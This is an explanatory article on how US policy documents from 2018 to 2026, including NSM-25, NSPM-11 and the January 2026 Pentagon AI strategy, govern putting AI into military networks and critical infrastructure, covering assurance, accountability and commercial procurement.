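# Integrating AI into US critical infrastructure and the Department of Defense: policy intent and safety implications

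## What it means to integrate AI into defence and critical infrastructure

Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into defence and critical infrastructure means connecting AI models to the networks, equipment and working procedures that armed forces and essential public services rely on. The US Department of Defense is putting commercial models into its offices, planning staffs and operational networks under a June 2026 presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) and the Defense Secretary's January 2026 AI strategy. The companies and public bodies that run US power stations, waterworks and railways are adding AI to their offices and, in places, to the equipment that moves water, electricity and trains.

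A September 2025 executive order gave the Department of Defense the secondary title "Department of War" for correspondence, ceremonies and non-statutory documents (summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). Only Congress can change the legal name, and it has not done so, although the House of Representatives voted for the change in July 2026 (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026).

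### The systems and the software

Under a 2001 federal statute, critical infrastructure means the physical and virtual systems and assets whose failure or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy divides it into sixteen sectors, which the State of Maine's public guidance lists as energy, water and wastewater, dams, nuclear reactors and materials, transport, communications, information technology, financial services, healthcare, emergency services, food and agriculture, chemicals, critical manufacturing, commercial facilities, government facilities, and the defence industrial base.

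Critical infrastructure is a wide category, and officials have had trouble deciding what belongs in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal work on critical infrastructure, is now shifting its focus from whole sectors to the particular systems whose disruption would do the most harm. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, calls these the "crown jewels". According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, Andersen does not class AI itself as critical infrastructure but thinks the data centres and communications that support it probably qualify.

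Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. OT runs dams, treats wastewater and directs road traffic. The main official advice on putting AI into OT is joint guidance that CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven other American and allied agencies. In that guidance, "safety" always means physical safety, because OT can injure people and damage property.

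The corresponding legal category for government systems is the national security system. The definition published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers computer systems that involve intelligence work, codes and ciphers, the command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission, but excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll and personnel. The same AI model can therefore come under different security rules depending on where a department installs it.

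Defence and critical infrastructure use several kinds of AI. Engineers have used statistical and machine-learning models in infrastructure for many years, to forecast demand or spot failing parts. Large language models, which write text in response to ordinary-language requests, are newer. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. This is awkward in a plant, where engineers expect a device to behave the same way every time. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. An AI agent is a model with tools and permission to carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database and then filing an order. On industrial sites, small predictive models tend to run close to the machinery, while language models tend to be used in the business offices.

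### Four degrees of integration

"Using AI" can mean anything from a chatbot in a browser window to a device that operates by itself. The most important factor for safety is how much can happen before a person acts, so the illustrative examples below are arranged on that basis.

| Degree of integration | Military example | Civilian example |
|---|---|---|
| A separate tool for staff | An officer asks a chatbot to summarise a long regulation | A utility's office staff use a language model to draft a maintenance report |
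| An adviser inside a workflow | Planning software ranks supply routes on the screen where planners already work | A predictive model warns a control-room operator that a generator is likely to fail |
| An actor whose actions a person approves | An agent prepares an order for spare parts and sends it once a supply officer agrees | Software prepares a new pump setting and loads it once an operator confirms |
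| An actor that proceeds unless stopped | A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires on an incoming missile unless the crew intervenes | A controller keeps shifting electrical load between lines, within limits, unless an operator overrides it |

When AI is a separate tool, the user chooses when to consult it and what to do with the answer. Its output changes nothing outside the tool until someone acts on it, and a bad summary can be discarded, though it can still do harm if a commander relies on it for an irreversible decision. When the software becomes an adviser inside a workflow, its output appears unprompted at the moment of decision, on the same screen as the instruments. The person still acts, and errors remain as reversible as before, but the person now accepts or rejects suggestions instead of asking questions. This introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's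 output when other evidence should lead one to question it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend putting such suggestions through the plant's existing change-approval procedure, which slows them to the pace of ordinary engineering review.

Approving a finished action is a narrower task. The software has already worked out what to do and how, and the action follows as soon as the person agrees, so any mistake has to be caught during the review. A supply officer with five orders a day can check each one, but an officer with five hundred will probably check a sample and approve the rest without checking them. Some actions are also easier to reverse than others. A supplier may accept a cancellation, but a surge of pressure in a water main may burst the pipe before anyone restores the old setting.

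When software proceeds unless stopped, an action goes ahead even if the operator is distracted or has not understood the alarm. The reason for accepting this is speed, since a crew may have only seconds to deal with a missile and an electrical grid needs constant adjustment. But speed also limits supervision, because an operator who needs thirty seconds to understand a warning cannot stop a change that takes effect in two. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Their remedies include fixed safety thresholds, independent sensors that bring a person back in, and a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

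The last degree does not require advanced AI. Ships' guns of this kind were in use long before language models, and the controller in the civilian example could run on a small model with one narrow function. A system's place on the scale can also change. An administrator who turns on automatic approval for an agent's routine orders moves that agent from the third row of the table to the fourth, perhaps without installing anything new.

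### Command over one domain, persuasion in the other

The Secretary of Defense can order the armed services and defence agencies to adopt AI, and did so in the January 2026 strategy, but no one has the same power over the country's utilities.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which covers the cybersecurity of national security systems, shows how far command extends inside government. It re-establishes an interagency committee whose directives bind every agency that owns or operates such a system. The director of the National Security Agency can also issue emergency directives, which apply even where a contractor runs the system on an agency's behalf. Each agency must keep an inventory of its systems and update it every year.

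The federal government is in a weaker position with civilian infrastructure. Private companies own more than 80 percent of the country's energy infrastructure, according to a CISA description in the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*. The Congressional Research Service explains that federal initiatives often depend on whether owners are willing and able to take part, pay for improvements and report breaches quickly, including breaches that could damage their reputation or bring legal trouble. The joint guidance on AI in OT is one such initiative, and owners can choose whether to follow it.

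Some sectors have regulators with binding powers. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the high-voltage grid operates under mandatory reliability standards. Federal agencies can also write conditions into their purchasing contracts. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge infrastructure owners to do the same with their suppliers, by demanding details of any AI in a product and a way to switch it off.

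The current administration has continued to rely on cooperation with industry. Its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" to protect public and private systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* interprets the order as governing AI through cybersecurity, procurement and infrastructure policy, without a regulatory regime for AI. The Biden administration put more weight on minimum security requirements. WaterISAC, which shares threat information across the water industry, linked that administration's 2024 infrastructure memorandum to a recognition that the voluntary approach has limits.

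Companies and agencies also need a forum in which to cooperate. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the coordinating bodies where they had held confidential discussions since 2006. The replacement, a set of councils called ANCHOR-CI, did not appear until 1 July 2026, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). Owners therefore lacked their main formal channel for discussing AI with the government for more than a year, while they were deciding what to do about it.

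Ordered and voluntary adoption carry different risks. An order can quickly give a very large workforce the same model, and any fault in that model then reaches all of them. Voluntary adoption is more uneven. A large utility may spend a year on trials, while a small water company acquires AI without deciding to, because some control devices now come with it built in.

### How the two domains depend on each other

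Defence and critical infrastructure fall under separate lines of authority, but their systems are connected. A military base in the United States typically buys electricity from a local utility and relies on commercial carriers for at least part of its communications. This dependence has long concerned policymakers. The Congressional Research Service notes that President Clinton's 1998 directive on infrastructure protection treated military and economic strength as dependent on each other and on critical infrastructure. FDD, a Washington think tank, relays warnings from US officials that Chinese intruders seek lasting access to American infrastructure partly so that they could disrupt services in a future crisis. An AI tool that weakens a utility's defences may therefore become a military problem, even if no commander approved it or knew of it.

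The second dependence is on computing. "The national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own," writes Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz. Large cloud companies built the computing capacity and a few laboratories built the models. Commercial providers can host even systems for classified work, and NSPM-12 instructs the interagency committee to ask the accredited providers for recommended security settings. The Pentagon can order an army unit to use a model, but it has to negotiate for the model itself and often for the machines it runs on.

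The companies in that negotiation also serve civilian customers. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses frontier AI such as Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws and passes the results to defenders in federal agencies and private companies, according to S&P Global (2026). The programme drew on Anthropic even though the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over contract terms. One programme does not show how heavily defence or critical infrastructure relies on any single firm, but it illustrates how a flaw in a widely used model, or an outage at a large data centre, could affect a military base and the utility that supplies it at the same time.

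### Alignment, assurance and accountability

People often use "safe" or "trustworthy" AI to cover three separate things. Alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain the system's effects and can face consequences for them.

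A fictional case in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC helps to separate them. An infrastructure company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, hoping to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. Suppose the developers train the model with a penalty for every missed failure but none for false alarms. The model will learn to flag generators at the slightest sign of trouble. It will miss very few failures, but crews will replace sound equipment too early, which the guidance identifies as the main risk in this case. This is an alignment fault because the model meets its training objective without serving the company's purpose.

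If the developers correct the penalty, the company still has to find out whether the new model is good enough, and a single accuracy figure won't show that. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generators will fail in the next month, and the model catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones. Five percent of 990 is about 50, so the crews receive about 59 warnings, of which only 9, or roughly 15 percent, are real. This is why the agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults. Even a well-aligned model provides no assurance until it has been tested in this way, first on test equipment and then in the plant under monitoring. If the company later changes how it runs the generators, the old results may no longer apply.

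In a hypothetical case, a generator fails without warning and a pumping station stops. The operations team had postponed an inspection because the AI model showed no fault, and the vendor had updated the model the week before. Good test results do not determine whether the team or the vendor is accountable. The agencies hold that humans remain responsible for functional safety, and they advise companies to assign roles in advance and log the AI's activity under its own identity. The log can show what the model recommended and when, but someone must still explain the loss and bear the consequences. If the generator is on a military base, NSPM-11 assigns that duty to agency heads and commanders in the chain of command. For a private utility, the answer depends on the company's contracts, its regulator and possibly a court.

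## How US government documents have stated the aim

Since 2018, American officials have given the same basic reason for putting AI into the armed forces: rivals will adopt it, and the United States should adopt it sooner and better. But they have disagreed about the conditions for using it. In 2024 the Biden administration listed things that national security agencies could not do with AI. In 2026 the Trump administration withdrew that list and told the agencies to move faster, leaving existing law, contract terms and the chain of command to set most of the limits. For civilian infrastructure, both administrations mostly told federal agencies to advise and assist the owners.

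### What gives each document its force

Congress passes statutes, which can bind companies and citizens as well as officials. Courts enforce statutes, which last until Congress amends or repeals them. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to officials in the executive branch. According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, orders are numbered, cite the President's legal authority and appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. An order cannot compel a private water company to do anything unless a statute gives the President that power.

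A presidential memorandum binds the same officials as an executive order. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that the substance of a presidential instruction, not its title, determines its legal effect. The practical difference is that a memorandum need not appear in the Federal Register, and a President can keep a national security memorandum partly or wholly secret. A successor can cancel an order or a memorandum on the first day in office.

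Directives and memoranda from the Secretary of Defense rank below the President's instructions. They bind only the department, and the Secretary can amend or waive them within the limits of statute and presidential policy. Action plans and commission reports bind nobody until someone with authority turns them into orders. The January 2026 AI strategy has more force than its name suggests because the Secretary wrote it as a series of instructions with deadlines.

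### From the 2018 strategy to NSM-25

In February 2019, the Department of Defense released a summary of its first AI strategy, dated 2018. The strategy made a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center responsible for spreading AI across the services. It called for faster adoption and committed the department to leading in "military ethics and AI safety". It set priorities for the department but did not prohibit any particular use.

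In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in combat and non-combat systems. Under these principles, AI should be responsible (people exercise judgement and answer for its use), equitable (developers minimise unintended bias), traceable (staff can understand and audit how it works), reliable (it has defined uses and passes tests for them) and governable (people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways). The principles apply across the department, but they set no penalty for violations and leave the amount of testing to lower-level guidance.

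Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its final report, published in March 2021, urged the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and recommended that only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission could only make recommendations, but Congress wrote several of them into later defence legislation.

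President Biden's main order on AI was *Executive Order 14110*, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2023). It required agencies with authority over critical infrastructure to assess each year how AI might make that infrastructure more vulnerable to failure or attack, and told the Department of Homeland Security to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require companies training the largest models to report their safety tests. The order left national security systems to a separate memorandum.

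Biden signed that memorandum, NSM-25, in October 2024. Like the documents before and after it, NSM-25 told agencies to adopt AI faster. It differed in the framework that came with it, which sorted uses by risk:

- **Prohibited uses.** Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. They could not remove the human from actions critical to a President's decision on nuclear weapons. They could not estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight.
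- **High-impact uses.** These included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone as a basis for military action, and classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist. Agencies could proceed only after extra steps, among them a written risk assessment, realistic testing, review by people who had not built the system, operator training and continued monitoring.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of the extra steps for a high-impact use, but had to record and report the waiver. The framework bound officials but gave outsiders no right to sue. Its value was that programme managers could use it, before deployment, to determine which uses to refuse and what evidence to collect for the rest.

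### Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he took office in January 2025, in an order that cancelled many of Biden's actions (the law firm Wiley, *Trump Administration Issues New AI Executive Order*, 2025). NSM-25 remained formally in place for another sixteen months.

The replacement, Executive Order 14179, came three days later. The text in the Federal Register (2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", with the stated purposes of promoting human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told agencies to review their actions under the Biden order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. It placed no duty on infrastructure owners and set no rule for military use. It affected defence mainly because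 later documents quote a sentence from it as their authority.

America's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 with recommendations for individual agencies. It proposed that the Pentagon list the workflows most worth automating and build a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems. It also proposed agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, and security standards for data centres that serve military and intelligence users. The plan warned that developers do not fully understand why frontier models produce particular outputs, and that the resulting unpredictability makes the models hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore recommended federal research on interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings), control and robustness.

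For infrastructure, the plan focused mainly on cybersecurity. It proposed a centre where companies in different sectors could share information about AI-related threats, and federal guidance on fixing weaknesses specific to AI. It also called for AI in safety-critical uses to be secure by design and able to detect tampering.

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI and security, took up part of that agenda. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order requires agencies to harden federal systems and work with companies on AI security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order puts the cyber defence of national security, Pentagon and civilian federal systems first among the agencies' tasks.

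### The January 2026 AI strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 is the most forceful of these documents in tone and the most specific about deadlines. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the department calls itself, sets out to become an "AI-first" force. Staff are to ask how they would have designed a procedure if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way rather than just add AI to the existing version. A planning office, for example, might drop several stages of drafting and review instead of giving each reviewer a chatbot. This can save more time, but it may also remove a stage at which someone used to catch mistakes.

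The strategy relies on seven "pace-setting projects". Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Ender's Foundry builds AI-enabled simulations. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is supposed to replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure", a phrase Hegseth does not explain. The last two are for the department's offices. GenAI.mil offers commercial models to three million civilian and military personnel, and Enterprise Agents develops methods for building agents that do administrative work.

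Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly to the Deputy Secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration to users within six months. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own. The central AI office ranks these by speed and impact.

Before the strategy, an office that wanted another office's data generally had to persuade its owner to share it. Hegseth authorised the central AI office to direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security guidelines. An office that refuses one of these requests must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. Each component also had 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data and how to access it. AI systems need this access to be useful, but a model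 or agent that can read many databases can also expose more of them if it fails or an intruder takes it over.

Hegseth told the department to remove obstacles to data sharing, security authorisations, testing, contracting and hiring. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He said new models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and contracts should allow any lawful use.

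Most of the limits on the strategy come from outside it. The board cannot waive statutes, and "any lawful use" excludes illegal uses. The memorandum neither mentions nor repeals the 2020 ethical principles, but it orders the central AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy. The detailed rules under the principles can therefore change while the principles formally remain in effect.

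The performance measures may matter as much as the legal limits. In the memorandum, Hegseth asked for figures on speed of deployment, length of operational cycles, use of AI systems and effect on the mission, but not for counts of errors, near misses or systems withdrawn after a failed test. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and mission effect, and exercises that do not meaningfully include AI face a funding review. A commander who stops using a model after finding it unreliable in tests will therefore have lower usage figures than one who keeps using a mediocre model, and will look worse unless the measure of mission effect is good enough to show the difference.

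### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It binds the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that builds or uses national security systems or has a national security role. Private utilities fall outside it. The policy has four parts:

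- **Adoption.** Agencies must find missions where AI would help, clear away unnecessary barriers and make frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** Agencies should start from commercial or open-source AI and use a range of suppliers. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customise one or build their own, and should share it with other agencies where possible.
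- **Assurance.** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. Agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

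The definitions of the four terms under assurance determine what a tester would have to show. *Reliability* is a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", so the test needs a written requirement and a stated set of conditions. A model that schedules aircraft repairs correctly at a well-connected base in peacetime may be reliable only under those conditions.

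*Robustness* is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". For the repair scheduler, a tester might cut the network, delete a third of the maintenance records and measure how much worse the schedules become. The definition requires "a level of performance" but doesn't specify the level, so one agency could accept a decline that another would reject.

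*Steerability* means that people can "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". This is closest to what the AI industry calls alignment, although the definition leaves open whose objectives count and whether they are good. If a commander asks the scheduler to favour readiness over cost and it does so consistently, it is steerable, even if the commander's choice was poor.

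*Controllability* means that someone can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and "take corrective action as needed". An operator must be able to see that the schedule has gone wrong and correct it. The definition sets no time limit for doing so and, unlike the 2020 principle of governability, does not refer to switching the system off. Nguyen interprets the standard as requiring a system that users can cut off the moment it fails. That is a sensible engineering goal, but the definition does not require it.

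NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which covers preparing for and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but none of its instructions uses the term, so the definition creates no duty for agencies. They may still plan for incidents under other rules.

NSPM-11 is in tension with the strategy that Hegseth issued five months earlier. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", whereas Trump ordered "rigorous" measures that include testing. Trump's memorandum takes precedence and requires the department to revise its policies to match. The Barrier Removal Board acts on the Secretary's authority, so it presumably cannot waive a presidential memorandum. However, it can waive the department's internal testing rules, and NSPM-11 leaves the details to such rules.

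### NSM-25 and NSPM-11 compared

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal notes that the new memorandum keeps the language on human accountability and civil liberties but discards several layers of pre-deployment review.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | Adopt frontier AI quickly, with safeguards | Adopt frontier AI quickly, with safeguards | Kept |
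| Human responsibility | Officials and commanders answer for the use of AI | Commanders, directors and agency heads answer for it | Kept |
| Civil liberties | Protections for human rights, civil rights and privacy | Compliance with the Constitution and privacy law | Kept in shorter form |
| Prohibited uses | A detailed list | Three general bans: censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
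| High-impact uses | A list, with minimum safeguards before deployment | No list, but an order to write a new governance policy | Dropped, with a replacement to follow |
| Tests of frontier models | Voluntary, through a civilian institute at NIST | Common methods from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Replaced |
| Vendor control | No general ban on vendors disabling a system | Agencies must prevent it, by contract or other means | Added |
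| Uncooperative vendors | No general duty to end contracts | Agencies must end contracts over a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy | Added |

An agency head may waive the duty to end a company's contracts for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the waiver to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note for contractors, predicts that the four parts of the policy will become contract requirements. The memorandum's demands would then apply, through contracts, to companies it does not bind directly.

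NSPM-11 also directs agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including from distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) therefore describes the memorandum as an attempt both to speed up adoption and to protect the technology from foreign theft and manipulation.

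### Four readings of the change

The administration argues that NSM-25 slowed the military down. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11, the White House calls the older memorandum outdated, accuses it of "ideological mandates" and blames it for dangerous dependence on single vendors. The fact sheet does not name a system that NSM-25 delayed, so readers cannot judge how large any delay was. Some delay is plausible, since written assessments and independent reviews take time. The charge about vendors is harder to reconcile with the text of NSM-25, which told agencies to simplify purchasing so that less experienced companies could compete. NSPM-11 goes further by requiring agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors at once. Writing on behalf of the advocacy group ARI in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the administration's updated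 military policies and its plans to hire technical staff.

Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees more continuity than change, apart from the rhetoric. Experts from both parties have argued for years that people in the chain of command should be accountable for military AI, and both memoranda adopt that position. A revision of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, was likely anyway. His doubts are about the people who will carry out the policy. The White House has spent its term claiming very broad executive power, so its promise of accountability under law carries less weight than the same promise would from another administration.

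Nguyen sees the memorandum mainly as a way to manage the government's dependence on commercial models through contracts, competition among suppliers and its own testing. On this view, speed and safeguards are both required. Nguyen accepts that it is still unsettled whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are acceptable. That question lay behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

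The privacy group EPIC offers the most critical reading. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the law protects many noncitizens too. A memorandum cannot take away constitutional rights, but this wording could lead officials to overlook noncitizens' rights, particularly in an agency that uses the memorandum as its list of obligations.

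Horowitz and EPIC disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Horowitz focuses on who bears responsibility, which has hardly changed, while EPIC focuses on what officials must do before they deploy a system, where safeguards have been lost. Some of the conduct on NSM-25's prohibited list, such as tracking people for exercising their rights, may be illegal anyway. But inferring a person's religion from biometric data is not clearly illegal in every national security setting, so the list prohibited a use that a general promise to obey the law does not clearly rule out.

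How much of the Biden-era procedure is permanently gone depends on the replacement policy. Trump told the interagency committee on national security systems and the White House budget office to write new rules for AI in those systems that match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The civilian rules, which the budget office issued in 2025, require testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact AI. Much of the Biden-era procedure will return if the committee follows these rules closely, but EPIC's description will remain accurate if the committee uses the qualifying phrase to depart from them.

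### The documents due in September and October 2026

NSPM-11 set deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026.

| Due | Document or action | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Updated Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of Defense |
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office |
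| 3 September | Classified annex | No official named |
| 3 September | Roadmap for computing, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and the budget office |
| 3 October | Faster procurement of models from several vendors | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence and NSA |
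| 3 October | Shared exchanges for data and models | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence and NSA |
| 3 October | First steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October | AI training curriculum | Pentagon and Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for AI risk management and baseline security | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence and NSA |
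| 3 October | Standard methods for testing and evaluation | Pentagon, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence |

News searches in early December 2026 found no announcement of any of these documents. That is weak evidence of delay, because agencies can meet several of the deadlines without publishing anything. The annex is secret. The risk strategy and the testing methods go to White House officials for review before publication, and the memorandum calls for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate". Other deadlines, such as the one for procurement changes, cover internal processes. The governance policy and the revised weapons directive matter most to an outside reader, since they would show which limits remain after the repeal of NSM-25.

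### What Congress has added

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises spending. Its provisions are statutes, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them and a new President cannot cancel them by memorandum.

Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 in December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued the AI strategy. The act orders the Department of Defense to adopt a policy on the security of AI systems and to develop security requirements for the companies that supply them. It sets up a team to develop a common way to assess AI models, and a senior committee to study much more capable future systems, including artificial general intelligence. With limited exceptions, it bans AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from the department's systems. The department must also tell Congress when it waives the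 review that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons.

Most of these provisions require assessments and reports. They do not restore the list of prohibited uses. The act for 2025 partly covers one item from that list by stating as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a President's nuclear decisions. A court would be unlikely to enforce this because it is a statement of policy, but the administration cannot repeal it alone.

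Congress was working on the act for 2027 when NSPM-11 appeared. Nguyen wanted lawmakers to use that year's defence and intelligence bills to write the memorandum's main commitments into law, including the revised weapons rules, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and money for independent evaluation. Without a statute, a later President could replace NSPM-11 as Trump replaced NSM-25. Horowitz urged close attention to AI in the same bills, because accountability within the executive branch works only if officials respect outside checks.

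### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Executive Order 14434 covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Wiley's client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone with the authority to amend them does so.

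The order changes the name but not the legal category. Like NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14179, it uses the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Both a small program that predicts when a pump will fail and a frontier model can meet this definition. Both may now be called "super intelligence" in federal documents, though researchers normally reserve that term for hypothetical systems more capable than any human.

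The Pentagon's central AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's programmes and partnerships continue. But its redesigned website lists only two leaders, and spokespeople declined to say who held other senior posts. The redesign has made it harder for outsiders to see who runs the programmes. This matters more than the new name because federal policy relies on named officials to answer for AI.

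Other agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some were still writing "AI" in early December. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies, because federal notices may use "SI" while state laws, contracts and vendors' forms use "AI". Suppliers will need to check which definition a Pentagon contract cites. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes to statutes, which only Congress can enact.

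## How commercial models enter military networks

The Department of Defense gives its staff access to commercial AI models mainly through GenAI.mil, a website it opened in December 2025 for about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The site first offered a version of Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was added more than a year after the department announced its contract with OpenAI. A commercial model must pass several decisions by different officials before staff can use it.

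| Step | Who decides | Evidence they see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Contracting officers, on terms set by the department's leaders | Price, the vendor's proposal, speed of delivery | The terms reward speed more than dependable answers |
| Hosting | Cloud-security officials | Security tests of the vendor's cloud | A configuration mistake exposes data |
| Authorization to operate (ATO) | A designated official for the network | Security plan, test results, known weaknesses | The official approves a secure system that gives poor answers |
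| Connection to data and tools | The data's owner, or the central AI office if the owner refuses | The user's clearance and purpose | The model can reach more data than the task needs |
| Release to users | Department leaders and commanders | The approvals above, and any trials | Staff use the model for work that nobody tested |
| Monitoring and replacement | The platform's managers and the vendor | Usage figures and fault reports | A new version handles familiar tasks differently |

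### Contracts and security levels

In summer 2025 the department announced contracts of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop. The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy set two primary criteria for later purchases, which are how soon a vendor can deliver its newest model and the model's "objectivity". The central AI office had 90 days to devise benchmarks for objectivity. Accuracy on military tasks is not a primary criterion, although a contracting officer may still ask for it. Programme managers must also demand documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. The department has already lost one planned supplier, Anthropic, whose Claude it intended to offer on GenAI.mil until the two sides fell out over limits on its use, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini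 in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

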